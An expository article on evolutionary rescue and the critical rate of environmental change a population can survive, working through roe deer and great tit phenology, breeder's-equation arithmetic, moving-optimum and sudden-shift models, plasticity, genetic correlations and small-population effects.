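# Rates of environmental change, rates of adaptation, and evolutionary rescue

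## What it means for a population to keep up with its environment

No population fits its environment perfectly, and the environment keeps changing. Individuals whose heritable traits suit the new conditions leave more offspring, and the offspring tend to inherit those traits, so the average individual comes to fit better over the generations. If the environment changes faster than the population can adapt, deaths exceed births and the population shrinks, possibly to extinction. Research on this limit uses two main ideas. The *critical rate of change* is the fastest sustained change that a population can survive. *Evolutionary rescue* is the survival of a population that would have died out had natural selection not adapted it in time. Conservationists hope for rescue, but doctors and farmers mostly dread it because, as *Modeling evolutionary rescue* by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues points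 out, a germ, tumour or crop pest that evolves resistance to treatment is also a rescued population.

People now also ask whether institutions and AI systems can keep up with their environments. Institutions revise their rules at a certain pace while AI changes the conditions those rules assume. Training selects an AI system's behaviour under one set of conditions, and users rely on that behaviour under others. Neither institutions nor AI systems reproduce and die as animals do, so the conditions behind a biological threshold need to be checked one by one before the threshold is applied to them.

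### A birth date that stayed put

Plard, Gaillard and colleagues (2014), in *Mismatch Between Birth Date and Vegetation Phenology Slows the Demography*, followed the roe deer of Trois Fontaines, an enclosed forest of 1,360 hectares in north-eastern France, from 1985 to 2011. Roe deer give birth in spring, more than 90% of them within a single month, and nursing mothers depend on young shoots that are at their best only briefly. During the study, spring temperatures rose by 0.07 °C a year. The vineyards of Champagne, whose flowering the researchers used to track the timing of plant growth, flowered 0.6 days earlier each year, but the deer's median birth date stayed at about 16 May.

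The *trait* here is the date on which a mother gives birth. The *optimum* is the trait value that gives the highest fitness in the present environment, and the *lag* is the distance between the population's average trait and that moving optimum. At Trois Fontaines the optimum moved and the average did not, so the gap between births and plant growth widened by about half a day a year, or two weeks over the whole study. (Textbook models draw fitness as a smooth hump with the optimum at its top. The deer data look more like a deadline: survival was flat for fawns born early enough relative to the plants, and fell steadily for those born later.)

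A fawn born before 12 May had about a 50% chance of living to eight months, against 24% for a fawn born on 31 May. Such a difference in survival, tied to a trait, is *selection*, and here it is strong. But selection among this year's fawns changes the next generation's birth dates only if daughters resemble their mothers for genetic reasons. The *additive genetic variance* is the part of the variation in a trait that offspring reliably inherit, and the *heritability* is its share of the total variation. Plard and colleagues estimated a heritability of about 0.13 from 28 mother–daughter pairs, but with so few pairs they could not rule out zero. The estimate itself is not unusual. *Climate change and timing of avian breeding and migration*, a review, gives heritabilities for laying date of 0.16 in great tits and 0.19 in collared flycatchers.

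A simple rule, the breeder's equation, joins these quantities:

R = h² × S

S is how far the successful parents differ from the average of their generation, h² is the heritability, and R is the resulting shift in the next generation's average. The *generation time*, the average age of the parents of a newborn cohort, also matters. Suppose it is four years in these deer. The plants' timing then shifts by 2.4 days per generation. To match that shift at a heritability of 0.13, the mothers whose fawns survive would have to give birth about 19 days earlier than the average mother. Hardly any mothers are that early, since nearly all births fall within one month. In an animal with the same heritability but a generation time of one year, a lead of less than five days would be enough. For the deer, a model that Plard and colleagues fitted to their data gave an expected shift in average birth date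 of about a quarter of a day in 27 years.

### Why selection can succeed while numbers fall

Fitness has two meanings. *Relative fitness* compares variants with each other. For example, mothers that give birth early raise more fawns than those that give birth late. *Absolute fitness* is the average number of surviving offspring per individual, and the population shrinks when it is below one. Relative fitness determines how a population evolves, but forecasting its numbers requires absolute fitness (Chevin, Lande and Mace 2010, *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*).

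In an invented example, two populations of 1,000 each have one early breeder in ten. In a harsh environment, early breeders leave 0.9 surviving offspring each and late breeders leave 0.6. In a milder environment, the figures are 1.2 and 0.8. Early breeders leave 1.5 times as many surviving offspring as late breeders in both environments, so selection acts identically on the two populations, even though both types leave more surviving offspring in the milder environment.

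| Generation | Share of early breeders (both places) | Numbers, harsh place | Numbers, milder place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 27% | 267 | 634 |
| 6 | 56% | 95 | 535 |
| 10 | 86% | 40 | 716 |

The share of early breeders follows the same course in both populations, but one population is recovering and the other is dying out. The second will keep shrinking even after the last late breeder has gone, because its early breeders don't replace themselves either. To recover, it needs a variant with an absolute fitness above one, either already present or newly arisen by mutation.

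The deer never reached that point. Plard and colleagues estimated that the population multiplied by 1.23 a year at the start of the study and by 1.06 in 2011. Spring came exceptionally early that year, and the underlying trend in the growth rate was a smaller fall of about 6%. The lag was shrinking the surplus of births over deaths, but the growth rate stayed above one throughout, so a census would have shown little wrong.

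Crowding further weakens the link between mistimed breeding and population decline. When many parents breed at the wrong time, the few that time it well face less competition for food, and their extra young can make up for the losses of the rest. *Mismatches between breeding phenology and resource abundance of resident alpine ptarmigan* reports that chicks survived less well when they hatched out of step with their food, but gives this compensation as a reason not to conclude that the population is declining.

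Dutch pied flycatchers, which winter in Africa, are closer to the harsh column of the table. According to *An Eco-Evolutionary Model for Demographic and Phenological Responses in Migratory Birds*, they now lay earlier, but not early enough, and their numbers have fallen where the gap between laying and the food peak is large. *Ten best practices for effective phenological research* reports declines of up to 90%. The cause of the declines is less certain. *Effects of Spring Temperatures on the Strength of Selection* found that selection for early laying strengthened and then weakened between 1980 and 2010, with no strong evidence that a mismatch with the caterpillar peak caused this change.

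### Adjusting without evolving, and moving away

Chevin and colleagues list two ways besides evolution that a population can close a lag. It can move to where the conditions that suit it now occur, or its members can adjust individually, without genetic change. Biologists call this individual adjustment *plasticity*, and it can happen within a single lifetime.

Great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, have kept up with a warming climate by breeding earlier. López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population*, analysed more than 12,000 breeding attempts between 1965 and 2023. Over that period, local temperatures rose by almost 2 °C and the birds shifted their breeding 16.5 days earlier, while the temperature they experienced during breeding hardly changed. The researchers attribute the earlier breeding to plasticity.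 *The evolution of labile traits in sex‐ and age‐structured populations* reports that laying dates and the peak of winter moth caterpillars, which the birds eat, have both moved about two weeks earlier at Wytham since the 1970s, so on average they still coincide.

Plasticity needs a cue that changes along with the environment, which is why the tits could do this and the deer could not. Great tits respond to spring warmth. In roe deer, day length appears to set the date of conception. The embryo's development then pauses for about five months, and that pause seems not to vary between females. Warming does not alter day length, so the deer get no signal that spring has moved.

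Even a good cue can lead to a badly timed response. In the Netherlands, winter moths' plastic response to warmer winters overshot, and their eggs hatched before the young oak leaves were out. *Phenological mismatch affects individual fitness and population growth in the winter moth* (van Dis, Sieperda and colleagues, 2023) reports a feeding experiment in which such mistiming greatly raised deaths among newly hatched caterpillars. Dutch great tits instead bred too late relative to the caterpillars they feed on and came under selection to breed earlier. *Recent natural variability in global warming weakened phenological mismatch and selection* (Visser, Lindner and Gienapp, 2021) reports that both the mismatch and the selection had recently weakened.

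Chevin and colleagues separate the contributions of plasticity and evolution using two slopes. One measures how far the optimum moves for each unit of environmental change, and the other measures how far individuals shift by plasticity. If each degree of warming moves the best laying date by five days and the birds adjust by four, evolution has to make up only one day per degree. A population can therefore follow its optimum closely for decades while evolving very little, and its record doesn't show how it would fare if the cue for the plastic response stopped working.

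A population can move away only if it has somewhere to go and a way to get there. The deer of Trois Fontaines live inside an enclosure, and many wild populations are similarly confined by the farmland and roads around their remaining habitat.

### Steady change and sudden change

Pease, Lande and Bull (1989), in *A Model of Population Growth, Dispersal and Evolution in a Changing Environment*, modelled a habitat moving across the landscape at constant speed, as climate belts do when glaciers advance. Individuals could disperse after it, and each local population could also adapt to the conditions where it stood. The species persisted if the habitat moved slowly enough, and more genetic variance made persistence easier. Robert Holt, who recounts this history in a box within the review by Uecker and colleagues, calls it possibly the earliest model of evolutionary rescue. Holt had noticed that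 the model becomes very simple for a population that cannot leave, such as one on an island. Such a population persists if its additive genetic variance in absolute fitness is at least as large as the rate at which the changing environment lowers average fitness, because selection then restores fitness at least as fast as it is lost.

In 1993 Michael Lynch and Russell Lande modelled a single population in one place, with an optimum that moves at a constant speed. This *steady change* is the usual way to represent a warming climate. The population's average trait eventually moves at the same speed as the optimum, a fixed distance behind it. The population persists if its absolute fitness at that distance is at least one. The critical rate is the speed at which fitness there falls to exactly one, and their model gives a formula for it.

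Holt met the population geneticist Richard Gomulkiewicz in 1991 and suggested that they work out the simplest alternative, in which the environment jumps once and then stays where it is. Their paper, *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995), introduced the term "evolutionary rescue". After such a *sudden change*, average fitness falls below one and the population shrinks, while selection raises average fitness. If average fitness passes one before the population becomes dangerously small, numbers recover, and a plot of population size against time is U-shaped. Gomulkiewicz and Holt asked how long the population would spend below a critical size; later models calculated the probability of rescue. Researchers on drug resistance had modelled this kind of race between decline and adaptation decades earlier, under other names.

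After a sudden change there is little time for new mutations, so survival depends heavily on *standing variation*, the heritable differences already present when the environment changes. A prolonged, steady change uses up this variation, so the population needs a continuing supply of new variation. Uecker and colleagues describe a theoretical result that illustrates the difference in species that reproduce both sexually and by cloning. More cloning lowers the chance of surviving gradual change, because sexual mixing keeps producing new combinations of genes, but it raises the chance of surviving sudden change, because clones pass on combinations that already work and that mixing would break up.

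### Three kinds of rescue

Evolution has rescued a population if the population survived and would have died out without evolving. Uecker and colleagues give an example with 100 replicate populations, of which 90 survive if they can evolve and 60 survive if the experimenter prevents it. Evolution therefore raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points. Provided that it never destroys a population that would have lived, it also saves three quarters of the 40 that would otherwise have died out. Rescue is hard to establish in nature because we can observe a wild population's history only once, and so can't see what would have happened if it hadn't evolved.

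Immigrants can also save a declining population. If they help only by adding to its numbers, the effect is called *demographic rescue*, and unless something else improves, it lasts only as long as they keep arriving. *Genetic rescue* works through the genes they bring. Whiteley, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic rescue to the rescue*, define it as an increase in population growth beyond what the immigrants' own numbers contribute. It usually works by relieving inbreeding depression, the loss of health and fertility that occurs when members of a small, isolated population have only relatives to mate with. Some authors use "genetic rescue" only for such cases.

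The best-known case of genetic rescue is the Florida panther. About 22 inbred animals remained when managers brought in eight panthers from Texas. Offspring of mixed parentage survived better, and the population went from shrinking by 5% a year to growing by 4%, eventually tripling. There was no comparable population without introduced panthers, so favourable conditions may have contributed, but the higher survival of the mixed offspring in particular points to the genes. The panthers' problem was inbreeding, so this was not evolutionary rescue in the strict sense, which requires adaptation to a changed environment. Genetic and evolutionary rescue overlap when immigrants carry variants that suit the new conditions and selection then spreads them.

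New genes do not guarantee recovery. Whiteley and colleagues list two wolf populations that each received a single immigrant. The Scandinavian population grew. On Isle Royale, in Lake Superior, individual wolves became fitter and the decline slowed, but the population did not grow, probably because its environment was getting worse. Whiteley and colleagues classify that outcome as *genetic restoration*, an improvement in relative fitness without an improvement in absolute fitness.

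## Steady change: the lag behind the optimum and the critical rate

In 1995, Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended Lynch and Lande's model of a steadily moving optimum. According to Uecker and colleagues, biologists still use the extended model to predict whether a species will survive forecast warming. Uecker and colleagues also derive the critical rate in a few steps from a simplified version that leaves out chance.

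### From the fitness curve to the lag

An individual's trait value is the sum of an inherited part and a part due to its circumstances, such as the food it had when young. Fitness falls away on both sides of the optimum along a bell-shaped curve:

fitness = Wmax × exp(−(trait − optimum)² / 2ω²)

Wmax is the number of surviving offspring that a perfectly adapted individual leaves, and ω (omega) sets the width of the curve. An individual at a distance ω from the optimum leaves about 61% as many offspring as a perfectly adapted one.

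| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k | distance the optimum moves per generation | varies |
| G | additive genetic variance | 0.5 |
| E | variance due to individual circumstances | 1 |
| ω | width of the fitness curve | 3 |
| Wmax | surviving offspring of a perfectly adapted individual | 1.5 |
| V | G + E + ω² | 10.5 |
| φ | share of the lag closed per generation, G/V | 0.048 |

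The population's growth depends on the average of this fitness over all its members, who are scattered around the average trait with variance G + E. The average works out as

mean fitness = Wmax × √(ω²/V) × exp(−lag² / 2V)

The square root term accounts for variation among individuals. Even when the average trait is exactly at the optimum, most individuals miss it by a little, which in the example reduces the population's offspring by 7%. Geneticists call this loss the *standing load*. The exponential term accounts for the *lag load*, the further loss that occurs when the average is away from the optimum.

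The average trait changes each generation by G multiplied by the strength of selection, which is the steepness with which the logarithm of mean fitness rises towards the optimum. (This is the breeder's equation in another form.) For a bell-shaped curve the steepness is lag/V, so each generation the population closes a fixed fraction of its lag, φ = G/V. Meanwhile the optimum moves on by k:

next lag = (1 − φ) × lag + k

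A population that starts on the optimum evolves slowly at first, because the top of the curve is nearly flat and selection there is weak. It falls behind. As the lag grows, selection strengthens and the population gains more ground each generation, until the gain equals the optimum's own movement. From then on the lag stays at

lag = k / φ

In the example, 1/φ is 21 generations. This is the *adaptation time*, in which the population would close nearly two thirds of the gap if the optimum stopped moving. The settled lag is therefore the distance that the optimum moves in one adaptation time.

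### The critical rate

The population persists if its mean fitness at the settled lag is at least one. Let r stand for the logarithm of Wmax × √(ω²/V), which is the growth rate per generation of a population centred on its optimum. Mean fitness equals one when lag² / 2V = r, so the largest lag that the population can survive is √(2Vr). Dividing that lag by the adaptation time gives the critical rate:

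kc = φ × √(2V × ln(Wmax × √(ω²/V)))

In the example, the largest survivable lag is 2.6 units and the critical rate is 0.125 units per generation. The standard deviation of the trait is 1.22 units, so the critical rate is about 0.10 standard deviations per generation.

| Speed of the optimum (k) | Settled lag | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| 0.10 | 2.10 | 1.13 |
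| 0.125 | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 3.15 | 0.87 |

The lag is proportional to the speed of change, but the reduction in growth rate is proportional to the square of that speed. Increasing the speed from 0 to 0.05 units therefore lowers the growth rate only a little, while increasing it from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers it by three times as much, so the effects of slow change don't reliably predict those of faster change.

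Halving the genetic variance to 0.25 almost exactly halves the critical rate, to 0.064. Fecundity has a smaller effect. Doubling Wmax from 1.5 to 3 triples the growth rate r but raises the critical rate only from 0.125 to 0.22, because the formula takes the square root of r.

According to the review *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski 2013), a population facing change above the critical rate dies out because all its members, including the best adapted, have low fitness. It usually still has genetic variance, at least until the last stages. Once numbers fall, the population does lose variation, which slows its evolution and hastens extinction. After a sudden change, the optimum stays still while a shrinking population catches up, but under steady change it keeps moving, so survival requires a growth rate that stays positive throughout.

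The decline can take a long time to begin. Suppose the optimum in the example moves at 0.15 units per generation, 20% faster than the critical rate, and the population starts perfectly adapted. The lag builds gradually, and mean fitness drops below one only in the 37th generation. Until then the population more than replaces itself, much as the roe deer of Trois Fontaines did.

With realistic values, Bürger and Lynch's model gives critical rates of about 0.1 standard deviations per generation or less. Kopp and Matuszewski accept this as a rule of thumb, but note that the rate can be higher when selection is strong, heritability is high or the population is large. They also found that if a population only had to keep at least 50 members for 50 generations, the optimum could typically move about 30% faster for large populations and hardly any faster for small ones. Much faster evolution does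 occur, but with high mortality. During one drought, average beak size in a population of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations while 85% of the birds died.

The formula also makes some simplifying assumptions. It assumes that many genes with small effects produce the trait, although Uecker and colleagues report that the approach may remain accurate with as few as 50. A single gene of large effect can let a population adapt faster for a time. The fitness curve is assumed to be bell-shaped, and on curves where selection weakens far from the optimum, the lag can grow without limit. The formula also assumes that the optimum moves at a constant speed. *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change* relaxes this last assumption in simulations where the change speeds up or slows down. Without plasticity, a population's tolerance of change in these simulations still rose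 in proportion to its additive genetic variance.

Whether a critical rate exists at all depends on the setting. Uecker and colleagues cite a model of a population spread across separate habitat patches in which slower change can cause extinction.

### Forgiving environments and the cost of variation

When a population is falling behind the optimum, a wide fitness curve allows individuals far from the optimum to leave offspring, but it also makes selection weak because the curve is flat. The table repeats the example with different widths and everything else unchanged.

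| Width of the curve (ω) | Share of the lag closed per generation | Largest survivable lag | Critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | none | none |
| 1.9 | 10% | 1.5 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2.6 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 4.5 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9.0 | 0.044 |

On all but the narrowest curves, doubling the width roughly doubles the lag the population can survive. It also roughly quadruples the lag the population develops at a given speed, because the share of the lag closed each generation is G divided by V, and V grows with the square of the width. The second effect is larger, so a wider curve lowers the maximum speed of change the population can survive. Kopp and Matuszewski call weak selection combined with a moving optimum a "slippery slope" because the population falls far down the side of the curve before selection is strong enough for it to keep pace with the optimum.

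At the other extreme, when the fitness curve is very narrow, even ordinary variation in the trait lowers mean fitness too much. With ω at 1, mean fitness is 0.95 even when the optimum is fixed and the average trait matches it, so the population is already dying out. The critical rate is highest at intermediate widths, where selection is strong but the standing load is low enough for the population to persist.

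Genetic variance speeds adaptation, but it also adds to the standing load. Raising G in the example increases the critical rate until G reaches about 6, twelve times its starting value, and beyond that the critical rate falls. At that point genes would account for 86% of all variation in the trait, far more than the heritabilities of 0.13 to 0.19 for the timing of breeding in deer and birds. More genetic variance therefore raises the critical rate over any range likely to occur in the wild. Variation that offspring do not inherit adds to the load without speeding adaptation, so doubling E from 1 to 2 lowers the critical rate from 0.125 to 0.111.

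### Random fluctuations and small populations

The timing of spring fluctuates around its trend from year to year. When an optimum fluctuates like this, the population loses more growth than it would from the lag alone. For example, a population may be two units behind the trend, with the optimum one unit further away in half of all generations and one unit nearer in the other half. The loss depends on the squared distance, which is then 9 or 1 and averages 5, whereas without the fluctuations it would always be 4. Long-run growth depends on the average loss on a logarithmic scale, because growth multiplies across generations. A population that grows by half in one generation and shrinks by half in the next ends up a quarter smaller.

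Adding independent fluctuations in the optimum to the worked example lowers the critical rate from 0.125 to about 0.115 if their standard deviation is one unit, and to about 0.080 if it is two units. A small part of this reduction occurs because the population evolves slightly towards each generation's optimum, and the next generation inherits that change even though its own fluctuation is independent.

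Fluctuations that persist for several years are easier for a population to follow, because selection then favors the same direction for several generations and evolution can reduce the mismatch. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, point out that such runs also make outcomes less certain, because one population may meet a string of bad years that another escapes. More persistent fluctuations therefore raise average fitness but can also raise the chance that a particular population dies out.

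*Genetic drift* also lowers the critical rate in small populations. Each generation's genes are a finite sample of the previous generation's, so the average trait wanders at random. In the example, this wandering alone would barely change the critical rate of a population of 50. Drift lowers the rate much more by removing genetic variance. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, G in a small population cannot be expected to exceed 2 × Ne × Vm, where Vm is the variance that new mutations add per generation. Ne, the *effective population size*, is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate, and it is usually well below the head count.

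If Vm is a thousandth of the environmental variance, as is commonly assumed, an effective size of 250 is just enough to maintain the example's G of 0.5. An effective size of 100 can maintain a G of at most 0.2, which gives a critical rate of 0.052. At an effective size of 50, the maximum G is 0.1 and the critical rate is 0.026. A population that has lost most of its members to hunting or habitat loss may therefore have a much lower critical rate than when it was large, though the variance takes generations to decline.

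Bürger and Lynch also found in their simulations that genetic variance fluctuates by chance and can stay low long enough for the population to fall fatally behind the optimum. All of these effects push the practical limit below the value the simple formula gives.

### Generation time and plasticity

Climate changes by the year, and species differ greatly in how many years a generation takes. Chevin and colleagues therefore rewrote the critical rate in environmental units per year, such as degrees of warming, and added plasticity:

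ηc = √(2 × rmax × γ / T) × G / |B − b|

Here ηc (eta) is the critical rate of environmental change, rmax is the yearly growth rate of a population at its optimum, T is the generation time in years, and γ (gamma) is the strength of selection around the optimum, equal to 1/V in the earlier notation. B is the distance the optimum moves per degree, and b is the distance plasticity shifts individuals per degree.

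In this formula, a longer generation time lets the optimum move further each generation but also gives the population more time to grow. With the same yearly growth rate, quadrupling the generation time halves the critical rate. In practice the reduction is larger because, as Chevin and colleagues note, the yearly growth rate rmax is roughly inversely proportional to generation time across species. If the proportionality were exact, quadrupling the generation time would cut the critical rate to a quarter.

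Higher mortality can even help a population adapt, by speeding up the turnover of generations. Uecker and colleagues cite simulations in which tree populations adapted faster to gradual change when more adults died. But faster turnover also exposes small populations to more random variation in births and deaths, and nobody has yet worked out when one effect outweighs the other.

Plasticity affects the critical rate through the difference between the two slopes. When individuals make four fifths of the required adjustment themselves, the critical rate is five times as high as it would be without plasticity. Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation*, estimated this effect in the great tits of Wytham Woods. For each degree of spring warming, the caterpillar peak moved 5.30 days earlier and individual females laid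 4.98 days earlier, leaving a difference of 0.32 days. With their other estimates (G = 2.62, γ = 0.0061, T = 1.81 years, rmax = 0.49), the critical rate is 0.47 °C a year. Without plasticity it would be 0.028 °C a year, just below the 0.030 °C a year forecast for the area under high emissions.

The figure of 0.47 is much less certain than it looks. Each slope has a standard error of at least half a day per degree, so the difference between them could easily be several times 0.32, or practically zero, in which case the formula gives an unlimited rate. The conclusion that the tits can keep up is more certain. With the other values unchanged, the difference between the slopes would have to reach five days per degree before the critical rate fell to 0.030 °C a year. When Vedder and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in their estimates, they put the probability of a critical rate that low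 at 0.001.

A bird with the great tit's genetic variance and strength of selection but a generation time of ten years would have a critical rate of about 0.095 °C a year with the tit's plasticity and 0.006 °C a year without it. These estimates use the relationship Vedder and colleagues report across 13 bird species, in which growth rate falls as generation time increases. Such a bird could survive the forecast warming only if its plasticity were effective.

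These rates may be too high for laying dates. Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, multiply the formula by one half because only females lay eggs, so selection on laying date acts directly on mothers but not on fathers, who contribute half of the genes. The correction would lower the Wytham estimates to about 0.24 °C a year with plasticity and 0.014 without. The tits' critical rate with plasticity would still be well above the rate of warming, but the rate without it, already slightly too low, would fall well short.

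The formula depends on the absolute difference between the slopes, so responding too strongly is as harmful as responding too weakly by the same amount. A response in the wrong direction is worse than none, because evolution then has to undo it as well as follow the optimum.

Plasticity may also lower rmax, for instance because the senses and physiology it requires need upkeep. The critical rate is proportional to the square root of rmax, so if plasticity halves the gap between the slopes, rmax would have to fall by three quarters to cancel the benefit. Chevin and colleagues cite a review that found such reductions to be widespread but weak. When the reduction is so large that fully plastic individuals could not replace themselves even at their optimum, an intermediate degree of plasticity gives the highest critical rate.

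Unreliable cues do more harm in environments that fluctuate. An animal often has to respond to one thing, such as the temperature in March, in order to match another, such as the food supply in May. Chevin, Collins and Lefèvre (2013), in *Phenotypic plasticity and evolutionary demographic responses to climate change*, give the average loss of growth for a population that responds plastically to random fluctuations and does not evolve. It is proportional to

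1 + a × (a − 2ρ)

where a is the plastic response as a fraction of the full adjustment, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the conditions that trigger the response and the conditions that later determine fitness. Without plasticity the expression equals 1. A full response to a perfect cue brings it down to 0. A full response to a cue with a correlation of only 0.4 gives 1.2, which is 20% worse than ignoring the cue altogether, while a response of 0.4 gives 0.84. The best response is as strong as the cue is reliable, and any response more than twice that strong does net harm. A climate that loosens the link between March and May can thus make a previously useful response harmful even though the animals respond exactly as before.

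Plastic responses also have physical limits, since body size and metabolic rate cannot keep rising or falling with temperature forever. Once a response levels off, b drops to zero for any further warming, and the whole adjustment has to come from evolution. For the great tits, the critical rate would then fall from the higher of the two values to the lower, even though warming had not slowed.

### Several traits at once

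A changing environment usually requires changes in more than one trait, and the same genes often affect several traits. Richard Gomulkiewicz and David Houle extended the critical rate to this case in 2009. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that the critical rate then depends on the genetic variance in the combination of traits that the environment favours, which can be very small even when each trait has plenty of variance on its own.

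The table covers two traits that each have the variances and fitness curve of the worked example. It compares the case where they are genetically independent with the case where they have a genetic correlation of 0.8, meaning that individuals with genes for a high value of one trait tend to have genes for a high value of the other. Speeds are distances per generation in the plane whose axes are the two traits.

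| Movement of the optimum | Critical rate, independent traits | Critical rate, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits increase equally | 0.109 | 0.194 |
| Only the first increases | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| One increases, the other decreases equally | 0.109 | 0.022 |

(The rate for independent traits is lower than the 0.125 of the single-trait example because scatter in the second trait adds to the standing load.)

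The correlation helps when the environment pushes both traits in the direction in which they already vary together. When it pushes them apart, selection has almost no genetic variation to act on, and the critical rate is nearly nine times lower than in the favourable direction. A biologist who measured only one of the traits would not detect this difference, because the heritability of each trait is one third in all three cases.

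In the middle row, the second trait becomes maladapted even though its optimum never moves. Selection for more of the first trait also increases the second, until selection against the excess balances this effect. At the critical rate, the first trait lags its optimum by 1.8 units, and the second, which started at its optimum, is 1.4 units above it. Geneticists call this the *flying-kite effect* because the population rises away from the optimum's path and then travels parallel to it.

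Some evidence of such constraints in nature comes from *Chamaecrista fasciculata*, a North American prairie plant. Chevin and colleagues cite work in which low genetic variance for a combination of traits was expected to limit its response to climate change. Traits can also be genetically correlated between the sexes. A male bird may influence his mate's laying date, for example by feeding her during courtship, and if his behaviour is heritable, his genes affect how fast laying dates evolve. The estimates of this correlation that Murray and colleagues use differ in sign between species. In great tits and song sparrows, genes for early laying in females tend to go with genes that make males advance their mates' laying, but in common gulls they tend to go with genes that make males delay it. Genetic correlations therefore do not always slow adaptation, and their effect has to be measured for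 each species and each kind of change.

### When the genetic variance does not stay constant

The derivation assumes that G is constant, but G can change in real populations. If it settles at a new value once the optimum is moving, that value can replace the old one in the formulas for the lag and the critical rate. The size of the lag, how quickly it builds up, and the critical rate all depend on which value of G is correct.

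Steady change can raise the genetic variance of a sexual population, because variants that were rare under the old conditions become common. Kopp and Matuszewski report increases of up to fourfold in models with effective sizes above 5,000, and little change below 200 to 300. In the worked example, a fourfold increase would raise the critical rate from 0.125 to about 0.42. The increase takes time, so it may come too late under rapid change. Because the formula assumes a fixed G, it underestimates the critical rate for large sexual populations whose variance has had time to increase.

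The claim that a moderately narrow fitness curve is best depends most directly on the assumption that genetic variance is constant. Populations under weak selection accumulate more genetic variance because selection removes less of it. Kopp and Matuszewski show that when the model includes this effect, the extra variance can compensate for weak selection, and the critical rate may rise as the fitness curve widens.

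Variance can also change with conditions. Chevin and colleagues note that in wild Soay sheep, body weight is less heritable in environments where selection on it is stronger, so the sheep evolve less than they would if heritability were fixed.

G may not be enough to describe asexual populations. The classical theory uses the same equations for sexual and asexual populations and allows only the amount of variance to differ. Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of the fittest*, compared theory for infinitely large populations with simulations of finite ones. Sexual populations matched the predictions, but asexual populations did so only up to a certain rate of change, then collapsed at rates the theory predicted they would survive.

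Sex mixes genes from many lineages, so the offspring of mediocre parents can be better adapted than either parent. Without sex, a lineage advances only by its own mutations, and in the infinite-population theory every later individual descends from one that was once at the optimum. The faster the optimum moves, the rarer individuals at the optimum become. An infinite population always contains a few, but in a finite population the last of them eventually dies without replacement, and the whole population then descends from a best type that is behind the optimum. Hall and colleagues call the resulting extra loss of fitness the *loss load*. It is separate from genetic drift and appears at population sizes where drift should hardly matter.

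In their leading approximation, the speed of environmental change at which a population begins to lose its optimal type rises only slowly with population size. With mutations of the size used in their main simulations, a population with room for 10,000 individuals reaches this point at about 68% of the speed at which infinite-population theory predicts extinction. With room for a million, the figure is 83%, and reaching 100% would take room for nearly half a billion. The result applies when mutations are small and frequent. With larger mutational steps, the gap between theory and simulation disappears.

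Huang and Waxman (2025), in *Effective decoupling of mutations and the resulting loss of biodiversity*, studied asexual populations so large that this kind of loss cannot happen. With a single bell-shaped fitness peak, the genetic variance is the same at every speed of change, a result that follows from their model rather than being assumed. The variance does depend on the speed of change when there are two peaks, which represent two ways of living in the same environment. In a static environment, two types can coexist, one on each peak, as long as mutation occasionally turns one type into the other.

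Movement of the peaks disrupts that exchange. Offspring of a parent on the trailing peak must cross the gap between the peaks plus the distance both have moved in the meantime, while offspring of a parent on the leading peak need to fall back by less than the gap. As the speed increases, fewer mutants reach the leading peak, and above a critical speed only one type remains. Huang and Waxman did not model population size, so this critical speed is a threshold for losing diversity and does not directly predict extinction. A population could lose one of its two types even when the rate of change is below the critical rate for survival.

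## Sudden change: the race between decline and adaptation

A new antibiotic, a chemical spill or the arrival of a disease can move the optimum a long way within one generation. In *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?*, Gomulkiewicz and Holt modelled the race between decline and adaptation after such a shift, if the optimum then stays put. They assumed a bell-shaped fitness curve and constant genetic variance, as in the model of a moving optimum.

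### The U-shaped curve

Each generation the population closes a fraction φ of its remaining lag, and its numbers change by a factor equal to its mean fitness. Multiplying these factors together gives its size after t generations:

N(t) = N(0) × W^t × exp(−(jump² / 2V) × (1 − (1 − φ)^(2t)) / (1 − (1 − φ)²))

Here W is the mean fitness of a population centred on its optimum. W^t is the growth the population would have had with no lag, and the exponential term accounts for all the losses due to the lag so far. The loss added each generation gets smaller as the lag shrinks, and the population reaches its smallest size, at the bottom of the U, when mean fitness returns to one.

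The table shows the formula's results for the population from the worked example on steady change (G = 0.5, V = 10.5, φ = 0.048, W = 1.39), with a starting size of 10,000 individuals.

| Jump of the optimum | Mean fitness just after the jump | Lowest numbers | Generations spent below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.90 | 8,300 | 0 |
| 4 units | 0.65 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 5 units | 0.42 | 71 | 9 |
| 6 units | 0.25 | fewer than 1 | 38 |

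A jump of five units instead of four lowers the population's low point by a factor of more than 20, because the loss of growth rises with the square of the lag and the population takes longer to get back to a lag it can survive. Population size at every point is proportional to starting size, so after a jump of five units, a population of a million would fall to about 7,100 and a population of 1,000 to seven. Doubling the genetic variance, G, to 1 raises the low point in the third row from 71 to about 680.

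As the last row shows, the formula allows a population to recover even from a fraction of an individual, because it limits accumulated losses but not growth. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore added a critical size, below which a few chance deaths, or a generation born all of one sex, can wipe out even a well-adapted population. The risk of extinction increases with the time spent below that size. The threshold of 100 in the table is arbitrary, and in reality the risk rises gradually as numbers fall.

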